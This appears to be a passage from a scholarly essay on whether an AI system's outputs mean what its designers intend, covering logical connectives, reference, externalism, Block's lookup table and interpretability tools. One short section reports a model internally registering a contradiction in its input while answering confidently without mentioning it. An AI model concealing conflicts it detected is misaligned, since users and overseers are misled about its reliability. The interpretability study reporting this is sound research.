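With the table for "or" repaired, "not" must have its normal table too. When P is true, not-P must be false. If both were true, every sentence would be true, because everything follows from a contradiction, but at least one sentence is false. When P is false, "P or not-P" is still true because it is a tautology, and the repaired table for "or" requires one of its parts to be true, so not-P is true.

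The tautologies-only valuation breaks compositionality. It makes both "The door is locked" and "The door is locked and not locked" false. Their negations should therefore have the same value, but the negation of the first is false and the negation of the second is true.

Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, object that the claim under discussion was that use alone fixes the meanings of logical words, and compositionality is an extra fact about meaning. This is a strong objection against philosophers who make that claim. A tester has a different difficulty. The truth of the sentences ought to be compositional, but a tester observes only the verdicts, and the verdicts of a speaker who abstains often aren't compositional, as with the coins under cups.

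Bonnay and Westerståhl also prove a result that fits uncertain speakers better. If the value of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true, whatever anyone believes, then "not", "and" and "or" still get their normal meanings. For example, not-P is true in exactly the situations where P isn't. The proof requires that every set of situations can be the value of some sentence. They also discuss a semantics that drops this requirement and lets a situation leave some matters open. Here, not-P holds in an incomplete situation if no way of filling it in makes P hold. "P or Q" can hold where neither part does, yet the valid inferences are still exactly the classical ones. This semantics is very close to that of the system that means "the records imply it". A tester can exclude such a reading only by finding out how the system handles a question its information leaves open.

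Murzi and Topey prefer to strengthen what the rules themselves require. Some rules start from an inference, such as the rule that if P leads to a contradiction, we can conclude not-P. Murzi and Topey require such a rule to hold within each valuation separately. The tautologies-only valuation makes "The door is locked" false, so it satisfies any inference from that sentence, including one to a contradiction. The rule then requires "The door is not locked" to be true, but this valuation makes it false, so the valuation is ruled out. The all-true valuation is also ruled out if the sign for a contradiction is a punctuation mark that can never be true. The solution is neat, but a model's written argument from P to a contradiction to not-P looks the same whether the rule holds within each valuation or applies only when P leads to a contradiction on all of them.

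The meanings of "all" and "some" are harder to settle. Bonnay and Westerståhl show that, even with compositionality, the rules are compatible with "all" ranging over only part of what there is, provided that part includes everything that has a name in the language. Suppose a building has ten named records and an eleventh, unnamed record that lists the door as open. A system whose "all records" covers only the named ten can accept "No record lists the door as open" without making a mistake in logic. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude this interpretation by requiring logical words to treat all objects alike. Murzi and Topey exclude it by requiring the rules to keep holding whenever the language gains new names. One test suggested by this second requirement is to name the eleventh record, ask the system about it, and see whether the system withdraws its general claim.

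### The gate that computes AND or OR

All of this assumed that the tester knows which output means "true". Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which is either high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) or low (0.2 to 0.7 volts). The output is high only if both inputs are high. With 1 for high and 0 for low, the same gate has two truth tables:

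| Inputs | Output | If 1 is "true": AND | If 0 is "true": OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Two functions related like this are duals. A tester can't use compositionality to tell which one a speaker means, because both have well-defined truth tables. Inference doesn't help either, unless the tester already knows whether the speaker's inferences preserve truth or falsehood. Suppose a speaker regularly infers P from "P ka Q". If "ka" means "and", the inference preserves truth. If "ka" means "or" and the speaker's apparent assents mark sentences as false, the inference preserves falsehood just as reliably, since P is false whenever "P or Q" is.

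Negation is its own dual, so "zu" still passed the test for "not" when the linguist mixed up assent and dissent. Duality therefore leaves the meaning of "and" uncertain but does not affect "not", the reverse of what happens with Carnap's valuations. For the same reason, a system can give P and not-P opposite values every time without showing which value is "true".

The philosopher Gerald Massey extended the swap to a whole language. *Indeterminacy and Assertion* sets out his dual manual for translating English. It exchanges "and" with "or", "all" with "some", "necessarily" with "possibly" and "yes" with "no", keeps "not", and replaces each predicate by its complement. "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes its contradictory, "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". To compensate, the manual treats every assertion as a denial. According to the manual, a speaker who seems to assert that all rabbits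 are vegetarians is denying that some rabbits are not. The ordinary and dual translations fit the speaker's behaviour equally well, but they attribute judgments of different logical forms to the speaker.

Massey gave a real, small-scale example. A friend of the philosopher John Searle believed that "hoi polloi" meant the elite, and also that English speakers generally used the expression ironically. The two errors cancelled out and nobody noticed. *Indeterminacy and Assertion* replies that more conversation would have exposed them. Someone who means a sentence literally defends it when challenged, while someone speaking ironically says that the challenger has missed the joke.

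### What the use of an output settles

The same paper compares the dual manual with an account of chess on which the players are playing "anti-chess", where the checkmated player wins, and both are trying to lose. This account fits every move they make. But winning is whatever competitors try to do, so if everybody tries to "lose" a game, "losing" it means winning. Likewise, if speakers offer certain sentences as information, defend them and rely on them, they are asserting those sentences, and calling the act "denial" changes only the label. Massey held that an interpreter has to guess whether an utterance is an assertion just as much as what it means. Hitchcock (1992), in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation*, defends Massey's manuals against a different critic, Robert Kirk. Still, the chess comparison seems convincing, because it is hard to say how asserting would differ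 from denying if the whole practice of asserting could count as denial.

Philosophers of computation have a similar dispute about the gate. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call a computation indeterminate when a physical system could be computing several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which. One way to avoid indeterminacy is to identify the function with the voltages, but Fresco and colleagues point out that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions. Another is to say that computation requires representation. Dewhurst, who argues against this position, notes that Mark Sprevak calls it "the received view".

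In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that what a gate's voltages represent determines which logical function it contributes. His example is a gate that connects two pressure sensors to a mechanical arm and gives a low output only if both inputs are low. In one set-up, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves if either sensor is pressed, so the gate contributes OR. In the other, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. The arm now moves only if both sensors are pressed, so the same gate contributes AND. Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts about the voltages and the arm are enough to account for the difference, and that talk of representation is a gloss on those facts.

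Both of them look beyond the gate's own table to its connections with the sensors and the arm, which matters more for someone testing a system. A classifier that only outputs 1 or 0 has few such connections to examine, but a model that acts on its answers has more. Suppose the model controls a delivery robot. Whenever it outputs 1 for "The door is locked and the alarm is on", it has the robot fetch a key and switch off the alarm before entering. When it outputs 0, it has the robot do one of these or neither, depending on further checks. The model is treating 1 as the verdict that both things hold. Shagrir adds that the swap can be extended to an entire system, including the robot, and some philosophers then appeal to facts about the environment.

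Once use has shown which output is assent, the system need only make correct inferences for "and". For "not" and "or", it must also really reject some sentences, including in cases where its information is insufficient. For "all", it must be willing to extend general claims to newly named things. A system can meet all these conditions and still be judging the sensor rather than the door, because sentences about either obey the same logic.

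## Whether facts outside the system fix what its words refer to

After confirming that a system uses "not", "and", "or" and "all" in the normal way, a tester still has to find out what its names and predicates stand for. The permutation argument shows that the truth values of the system's sentences don't determine this, however many she collects. Quine developed the argument using what he called proxy functions, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a well-known version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981).

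### Swapping the referents

In this constructed example, a language has two names, "Front" and "Back", and one predicate, "is locked". The building it describes has a locked front door and an open back door.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Front" | the front door | the back door |
| "Back" | the back door | the front door |
| "is locked" | applies to a door if it is locked | applies to a door if the other door is locked |
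| "Front is locked" | true, because the front door is locked | true, because the door other than the back door is locked |
| "Back is locked" | false, because the back door is open | false, because the door other than the front door is open |

The change to the names and the change to the predicate cancel out. They would still cancel out if someone unlocked the front door, so nothing that happens in the building could make a sentence true on one interpretation and false on the other. A compound sentence has the same truth value on both because its parts do, and "Something is locked" is true on both whenever at least one door is locked.

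The method works for any number of objects. A proxy function assigns each object a proxy that no other object has. Each name then refers to the proxy of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of each physical object is the rest of the universe. Putnam described a way for "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees without changing the truth value of "A cat is on a mat" in any possible circumstance.

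Unlike the judgments about the door and the sensor, the usual and swapped interpretations agree in every case, so a building manager loses nothing by ignoring the swap. The swap matters for theory. If the right truth condition for every sentence isn't enough to settle that "Front" refers to the front door, then either something else settles it or nothing does. Quine accepted that nothing does, apart from a choice of how to translate the speaker's words.

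Speakers might try to settle the matter by adding that "Front" refers to the door that causes people to use that name. Putnam replied that this is only another sentence, and an interpreter can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with everything else. Any proposal about what fixes reference needs the answer Lewis gave in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), that a constraint on reference doesn't have to be a sentence speakers accept. If causes fix reference, the front door must actually have caused people's uses of "Front", whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

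### Foster's problem

The swap changes what the words refer to but keeps each sentence's truth condition. In 1976, the philosopher John Foster raised a problem in which the truth condition itself is wrong. Davidson had proposed that a theory of truth for a language could serve as a theory of meaning. Such a theory has axioms for words and for ways of combining them, and from these anyone can derive a theorem for each sentence, such as:

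"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

That looks like a statement of what the sentence means. But "if and only if", as these theories use it, requires only that the two sides have the same truth value. Snow is white and grass is green, so this theorem is equally true:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

A theory could therefore be right about which sentences are true and still be wrong about what they mean.

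Allowing only very weak rules of inference keeps unrelated facts, such as facts about grass, from entering the theory during a derivation. Pietroski, in *Fostering Liars*, shows that such facts can enter through the axioms instead. Suppose that Bert yells. Then "snores" is true of a thing if and only if that thing snores and Bert yells. From this axiom, the weak rules yield the theorem that "Ernie snores" is true if and only if Ernie snores and Bert yells.

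Davidson replied that the theorems have to be laws about the speakers of the language, and that laws must also hold in circumstances that haven't arisen. If a drought turned all the grass brown, English speakers would still be saying something true with "Snow is white", so the theorem about grass is not a law. A tester who looks for divergent cases, such as the tampered sensor, applies the same requirement.

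The requirement doesn't help if the irrelevant addition could not have been false. Pietroski adds the equation e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, so that "Ernie snores" is true if and only if Ernie snores and the equation holds. No drought or other change could make this theorem fail. Similarly, "All snow, if there is any, is snow" and "All grass, if there is any, is grass" are true in every possible circumstance but have different meanings. Davidson also required a theory to work for a whole language at once, but such a theory can contain the same kind of addition.

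A defender could prefer the simplest theory. Pietroski answers that a critic can find rivals that are just as simple and lawlike by any independent standard. Even if that claim is too strong, the defender must justify preferring simplicity. If a sentence has a truth condition and no further meaning, it is hard to see why one correct statement of that condition should give the meaning better than another.

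### Naturalness

Lewis proposed in 1984 that some properties, which he called natural, are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real similarities between things. Two electrons are really alike in having the same charge, but a teapot and a lighthouse are not alike merely because their proxies under some function are both locked. On his view, if several interpretations fit a speaker's use of words equally well, the correct one assigns the most natural properties.

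This rules out most permuted interpretations, since a proxy function on a large world reinterprets ordinary predicates as arbitrary lists of objects. It also counts against "snores and Bert yells". It is less effective against the added equation. If a property is just the collection of its possible instances, as Lewis often took it to be, then snoring and snoring while e^(iπ) + 1 = 0 are the same property, so neither can be more natural.

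Naturalness also helps little in the door case. A sensor's reading is about as natural a property as a door's being locked, and the system's designers have no special authority over which is more natural. If the system has learned to follow the sensor, its verdicts fit a judgment about the sensor better than one about the door, and an interpreter who combines fit with naturalness will probably choose the sensor judgment. The designers then get the meaning they intended only if the system's behaviour already matches it.

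An example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) shows how fit and naturalness can conflict. A network has learned to make a light blink for photographs of stop signs, but it may be responding to a complicated pattern in the pixels, perhaps one that no human language can describe. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign, or a slight rotation of the photograph, can then change the output although a person would still see a stop sign. These outputs are mistakes if the light means "stop sign", which is the more natural interpretation. If it means the pixel pattern, the interpretation fits every output and the network never makes a mistake. Someone who uses naturalness to fix meaning has to say how much misfit it can outweigh.

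### Causal history and community use

Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a network for the meaning of its outputs is like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people treat it. They therefore turn to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside its user. They draw mainly on Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, other people pick up the name, and eventually someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can use it to refer to him. According to Kripke, each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't have that intention, so the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor.

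Cappelen and Dever apply this to SmartCredit, an invented system with which a bank turns down a customer called Lucie for a mortgage. SmartCredit never named anything and has no intention to follow anyone's usage, so they suggest that its training takes the place of a naming ceremony:

1. Programmers label past applicants "high risk" or "low risk".
2. The network produces its own output for each applicant.
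3. A scoring function measures how far the output is from the label.
4. A training procedure adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error, and the process repeats.

On this account, SmartCredit's output concerns high risk because the training compared its outputs with labels for high risk.

The labels may not stand for exactly one property, though. Suppose a programmer, Pat, marks three people "high risk" by mistake. If the output stands for whatever the cases with that label have in common, it means something like "high risk, or one of those three people". If it stands for the property Pat meant to mark, it means "high risk", and the three labels are errors. Pat might also invent applicants to enlarge the training set. Since there is no fact about whether invented people would repay a loan, their labels may record only whom Pat would consider high risk. The output would then be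 a claim about Pat's opinion.

The same choice arises for the door. If all the training examples come from days when the sensor worked, the cases labelled "true" share both a locked door and a sensor reading of "locked". The common-property version doesn't determine which of these the output refers to. On the version that relies on the labeller's intentions, the output refers to the door, so it means what the designers wanted even if the system follows the sensor.

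Cappelen and Dever recommend whichever account of reference gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, rather than simply adopting the labeller's intentions. They adapt a principle of Timothy Williamson's, which concerned the knowledge of the one being interpreted. In one of their examples, SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, and how much this matters depends on the scoring function. If the network gives a high-risk person a probability of 0.001 of being high risk, instead of 0.01, one common penalty, the Brier score, rises by less than 2%, from 1.9602 to 1.9960, while another, log-loss, rises from 2 to 3. They imagine that a theory of reference built on the Brier score makes the output mean "high risk", while one built on log-loss makes it mean "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one".

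The bank's policy partly determines which meaning gives it more knowledge. If the bank never lends to speculators, "high risk" is more useful, because it gives a good reason to refuse Lucie and the longer alternative doesn't. If the bank does lend to speculators, the longer alternative may give it more knowledge about them. So when the designers and the system differ, the output's meaning depends on what users want to know, rather than automatically following either of them. That may suit a bank trying to make sense of its software, but it is awkward for a tester, because the bank could change what "high risk" means in SmartCredit's output by changing its lending policy, even if all the answers stayed the same.

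Training that continues after a system goes into use also makes it harder to determine what its words refer to. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories until its outputs no longer match many of its original labels. It might have corrected doctors' mistakes in those labels, found a medically better category than cancer, or drifted to an unimportant feature of blood chemistry. Whether its output still means "cancer" depends on whether the word's reference stayed the same through these changes, and they think many such questions have no answer until a community of speakers settles on one.

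Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different worry about explaining meaning by outside facts alone. Training starts from random connection strengths, which influence the resulting model. Two models trained on the same text have the same links to the community that wrote it, so a pure externalist cannot explain how different starting points could affect meaning. Søgaard leaves open whether externalists need to explain this, and favours a mixed view in which a model's internal organisation may fix the meaning of words such as colour terms, while the meaning of proper names depends more on chains of use.

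### Speaker intentions

Kripke's chain already includes an intention, and some philosophers give intentions a larger role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

- An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
- Language models can't plausibly have them.

They defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners, who can see what it is, may interpret her as talking about the equipment, but what she said still seems false because she meant the animal. The same applies to unambiguous words, since any string of sounds or marks could have meant something else in another language. A speaker has to connect her words with one set of conventions,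 but she needn't do so consciously. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word "bat".

For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how models process text. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are short strings of characters that need not match meaningful units. It represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

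The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. The layers of a modern language model repeatedly change a token's vector according to the words around it, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. This weakens that part of the case, although a difference between vectors is not an intention. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second premise altogether and defend the view that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They call it a fallacy to argue that a system which predicts text must be only a text predictor. A banknote, for example, is woven linen and cotton, but it is also worth money. We therefore can't infer what a model lacks just from how it works, though this doesn't by itself establish that a model has intentions.

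On the inferential-role view, an internalist could reply that perhaps a model means conjunction by "and" because it follows the introduction and elimination rules for that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that these rules give "and" its meaning and that a model obeys them. They still deny that its "and" means anything. The letters A and B in the rules are placeholders, and the rules describe conjunction only if what fills them is true or false. An electronic AND gate has the same pattern, but its 1 and 0 could stand for bright and dim rather than true and false. Since a model's outputs express nothing true or false, they conclude, its "and" doesn't express conjunction. This objection depends on the rest of their argument to show that the outputs express nothing true or false. If "The door is locked" had a meaning in the model's output for some other reason,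 the objection to "and" would no longer apply.

Externalists think history supplies such a reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, and Gödel actually proved it. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets its words in a similar way. They add that if reference needs an intention, it must be a very slight one, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it.

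Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention of this kind can't select one meaning of "bat". They also object to the view that a name refers to whatever caused most of its occurrences in the training data. On that view, if most occurrences of "Muhammad" trace back to a famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The example is effective against a crude causal theory, but an externalist could also count the current conversation as part of the name's history.

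They then consider a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* text with the same statistics as the English text would probably end up with the same connection strengths and outputs as a model trained on English. The permutation argument shows how two communities could write identical texts and make the same sentences true while referring to different things. An externalist can accept all this and still say that the two models' words mean different things, because different communities wrote their training texts. The example is a stronger objection to the idea that a model's internal numbers alone determine what its words refer to.

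If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the designers' meaning can't conflict with the system's, because the system has none. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning by treating the output as if a competent speaker had written it. If a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful. A designer can interpret "The door is locked" in the same way. But her interpretation doesn't change which facts the output depends on, so she still needs to know whether the output will change when the door opens or only when the sensor's reading changes.

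### What the sentence means and what the system judges

A guard who speaks no English has instructions to say "The door is locked" whenever a green lamp is on. The sentence is about the door because English speakers use those words that way, and listeners can rely on that meaning. The sentence is usually true, and its public meaning is the one his employer wants, but the guard has judged only that the lamp is on, not that the door is locked.

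According to Pietroski, a sentence can differ in truth from the claim someone makes by uttering it. Suppose a box contains four sentences: "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 2 = 5", "3 + 3 = 7" and "Three of the sentences in the box are not true". If the fourth sentence were true, only two of the sentences would be untrue, so it can't be true. That makes three untrue sentences, so someone who utters the fourth sentence makes a true claim. Pietroski concludes that ordinary sentences don't have truth conditions, although people can use them to make true claims. One can reject this general conclusion and still accept that finding a sentence's truth condition is a different task from finding what its user judges.

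For a language model that writes English, community use is the most plausible source of public meaning. It explains why "The door is locked" is false when the door is open, even if the model has followed a tampered sensor perfectly, and why designers can't change the sentence's meaning by private agreement. But the explanation is the same whether a model follows the sensor or weighs all the evidence about the door, so it can't show which judgment the model makes.

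Externalists can also apply their theory to the judgment. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. The bolt's position causes the sensor's reading, which causes the log entry, so both the door and the sensor are sources of the system's information. They hold that the dominant source depends partly on what interpreters care about. People usually care about the door, so on this account the system probably refers to the door, even if it would keep answering "true" with the door open and the sensor stuck.

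In a constructed case, two buildings have identical networks that output only 1 or 0. The networks started with the same random settings and were trained on the same inputs and labels in the same order. A guard produced the first network's labels by trying the door. A clerk produced the second's by copying the sensor's readings, because the owner wanted a system that reports on the sensor. The labels matched because the sensors worked throughout training. Later, someone opens both doors and tampers with both sensors, and both networks output 1. If the labeller's intention fixes meaning, the first network's output is false and the second's is true. A tester could learn this only by finding out how people made the labels, since the networks have the same numbers inside and would give the same output for any input. Someone who thinks internal processing decides what a system judges would say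 that both networks made the same judgment.

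## The view that internal processing decides

Two networks with identical connection strengths compute every answer the same way, regardless of who made their labels. People who think internal processing determines what a system judges usually start from the reverse case, in which two systems give the same answers but reach them differently.

### Block's lookup-table machine

The American philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types. Only a finite number of typed conversations fit into an hour, so in principle a team of programmers could write down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Block's machine stores this list and works as follows:

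1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types the next sentence in it, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A, B and C, types the next sentence, and carries on like this until the hour is over.

The machine's replies are as sensible as its programmers could make them, but it only matches strings of characters. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and credited the programmers with its conversation.

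Suppose a judge describes the building with the locked door and asks about the tampered sensor, the dead sensor and the stuck sensor. The machine gives the verdicts the programmers would have given. It also uses "not" and "or" correctly, infers that a locked door keeps visitors out, and takes back its answer when the judge describes a photograph of the open door. It would pass any behavioural test that takes less than an hour. But because the programmers stored every conversation whole, nothing inside the machine keeps track of the door or the sensor, or turns a sentence into its negation. Its behaviour is therefore a bad guide to which judgment it makes, if it makes one at all.

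An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. If there were 20 sensible choices for each next word, a conversation of only 100 words could go in 20^100, or about 10^130, different ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, since he was asking what intelligence is rather than how to detect it. The size still matters for testing, because a real system that answers a wide range of new questions well can't be using a complete table. Its behaviour therefore rules out that method, but less extreme alternatives are much harder to rule out.

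### Same function, different method

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had terms for this difference, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations.

Two systems can be weakly equivalent without being strongly equivalent, as a task from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows. Given a list of n numbers between 1 and n, the system has to determine whether every number from 1 to n occurs in it. For n = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and the list 1, 2, 2 fails. One method sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. Another looks for duplicates, because a list of n such numbers with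 no duplicates must contain all of them. The two methods give the same answer for every possible list. On the internal-processing view, a system that sorts is judging that the sorted list matches a pattern, while one that looks for duplicates is judging that no number occurs twice. The second judgment is a negative existential, like the judgment that there is no record of the door being open, so the two systems' answers of "true" have different logical forms.

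Someone who holds this view has to say how much two systems' methods must differ before they count as making different judgments. Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing a brain with a language model, since the two have different basic operations. They prefer to compare broad features of a process, such as whether the system makes attempts and revises them. That standard is too loose here, because a system that makes judgments about the door and one that makes judgments about the sensor might revise their attempts equally often. The view needs a standard in between, such as whether the systems rely on the same intermediate results.

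Different methods also tend to produce different behaviour on some inputs. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Richardson and colleagues report that it predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits those choices when researchers remove the task's instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. This evidence that Centaur works differently from people came from changing its inputs and observing its outputs.

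### Reading attitudes and concepts from activations

If the answer depends on a system's internal processing, it is natural to look there. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires, degrees of confidence and similar states directed at a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Other work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms of AI systems, has often looked for single concepts or the steps of an algorithm.

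A central challenge for this programme is to build a system that records all the relevant propositional attitudes of an AI system over time, which Chalmers calls thought logging. A good log would settle the case of the door, because it would record whether the system, when it answered "true", believed that the door was locked or that the sensor read "locked". Finding the concepts "door" and "locked" active at the same moment would be less informative, since concepts alone don't amount to a judgment.

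Nobody has built such a log, but some methods do read concepts that a model never mentions in its answer. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, present one called Concept Lens. It starts from an activation, which here is the vector for one token at one of the model's layers. An older method, J-lens, estimates which single words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Concept Lens uses these words as clues to whole phrases:

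1. It takes words that J-lens ranks highly, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate concepts, such as "black hole".
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris, and records the model's activations during that sentence.
3. It subtracts the activations that are normal for the neutral sentence. What remains is a direction that represents the candidate.
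4. It ranks the candidates by how closely their directions agree with the original activation.

In one example, the language model Qwen3-14B gave the same answer, 6, to two counting problems. At layer 32, Concept Lens found "combinations formula" for one and "permutations without repetition" for the other. Order matters in a permutation but not in a combination. In two invented problems, for instance, there are 6 ways to choose two people out of four and 6 ways to award a first and a second prize among three people.

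This example gives the internal-processing view less support than it may appear to, because the model received two different problems. With one more person in each of the invented problems, the answers would be 10 and 12, so a tester could tell the formulas apart from behaviour alone. The readout made it possible to do this from one answer instead of several questions. Strong equivalence would fail in the relevant way only if the model answered the same problems by different routes.

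Another pair of cases comes closer to showing a difference that isn't visible in the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered that Noor was the youngest whether the statements it had read were consistent or contradictory. Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent statements and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory ones. The model apparently registered the conflict and answered anyway. A follow-up question might have revealed this, but a tester who saw only the answer would have had no reason to ask it.

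A concept that can be read from a model's activations might still play no part in producing the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this with 2,400 prompts that describe a concept without naming it and ask for one of its properties. They replaced the direction for the right concept in the model's activations with the direction for another. Across five models, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the ten most likely next words in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions of the same size. So these directions often affect the answer, but swapping them also often fails to change it.

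The method also often misses the expected concept. It ranked that concept in its top ten for 36.6% of the prompts with J-lens, and for 54.5% with a newer lens. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain which concepts a model uses to reach an answer. A miss may mean that the method failed, or that the model reached its answer another way.

### Whether equal outputs force equal internals

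The case for looking inside a model would be weaker if systems with the same outputs always had the same internal states. Whether they do is partly a mathematical question, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a positive result about the last step of a network's computation.

At that step, a language model has turned its input x into a list of d numbers, its final hidden state h(x). It multiplies this state by a readout matrix W, which has one row for every word or word-part in the model's vocabulary. The result, Wh(x), is a list of scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a second model has state h\*(x) and readout matrix W\*, and that

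W\*h\*(x) = Wh(x)

for every input x under comparison. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that h\*(x) = Gh(x) for all of those inputs. In other words, a fixed linear transformation turns either model's final states into the other's.

The proof starts with d words whose rows in W are linearly independent. The corresponding rows in W\* are also linearly independent. If V and V\* are the square matrices made of these rows, then V\*h\*(x) = Vh(x). Since V\* is invertible, h\*(x) = (V\*)⁻¹Vh(x), and the matrix (V\*)⁻¹V is the same for every input.

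The theorem permits differences like the one in this constructed example. One model has the state (2, 1) and the row (1, 3) for a certain word, so the word's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A second model doubles the first number in every state and halves the first number in every row. Its state is (4, 1) and its row is (0.5, 3), so the score is still 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 5.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

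- The two models have exactly the same scores on all the inputs, which is much more than giving the same answers.
- Their final states have the same number of dimensions, d.
- The first model's states vary in all d dimensions over those inputs.
- Both readout matrices have rank d, so that no direction in the state is invisible in the scores.

If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the transformation can include a shift as well as a matrix, which makes it affine. This matters for probes, the small classifiers people train to read a feature from activations. An affine probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and adds a constant. If one reads "the door is locked" from the first model's final state, another can read it from the second model's final state and give the same score on every input. An affine probe of the final state therefore can't find a feature in one model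 that is missing from the other.

Lee and Kondor also show why the restriction to simple probes is less arbitrary than it looks. A limited family of probes works equally well after any affine change of coordinates only if it consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. For affine probes, that degree is 1. Some features need a higher degree. In a test with artificial states, where the feature was whether two hidden values were equal, a linear probe did no better than guessing, while a quadratic probe was right every time.

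But the theorem is compatible with Block's argument. It doesn't constrain how a network arrives at its final state, so a network that sorts and one that looks for duplicates can both satisfy it. So can a lookup table that stores a final state for each input and then applies a readout matrix. Its final states would be a linear transformation of a thinker's, but it would do none of the thinker's processing. Lee and Kondor do not settle what happens in earlier layers, where a difference between judging the door and judging the sensor would probably appear.

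Real models also never have exactly the same scores. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from a similar theorem about exact equality and ask whether it still holds approximately when models differ slightly. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for each output to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero if the models have the same probabilities. They prove that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while no linear transformation comes close to relating their final states.

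The construction uses a classifier with several labels. Each label has a direction, and each input's state points mostly in the direction of one label. The second model shuffles the directions among the labels and moves the states with them, so that each input still points to its correct label but has different neighbours. Lengthening the readout vectors then makes both models more confident without moving the states. The results for one such pair are below, where the similarity score is 1 if a linear transformation relates the two sets of states perfectly.

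| Length of readout vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained the same image classifier more than once on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. The runs show that about equally good classifiers can differ internally, but they aren't an example of the theorem about nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1.

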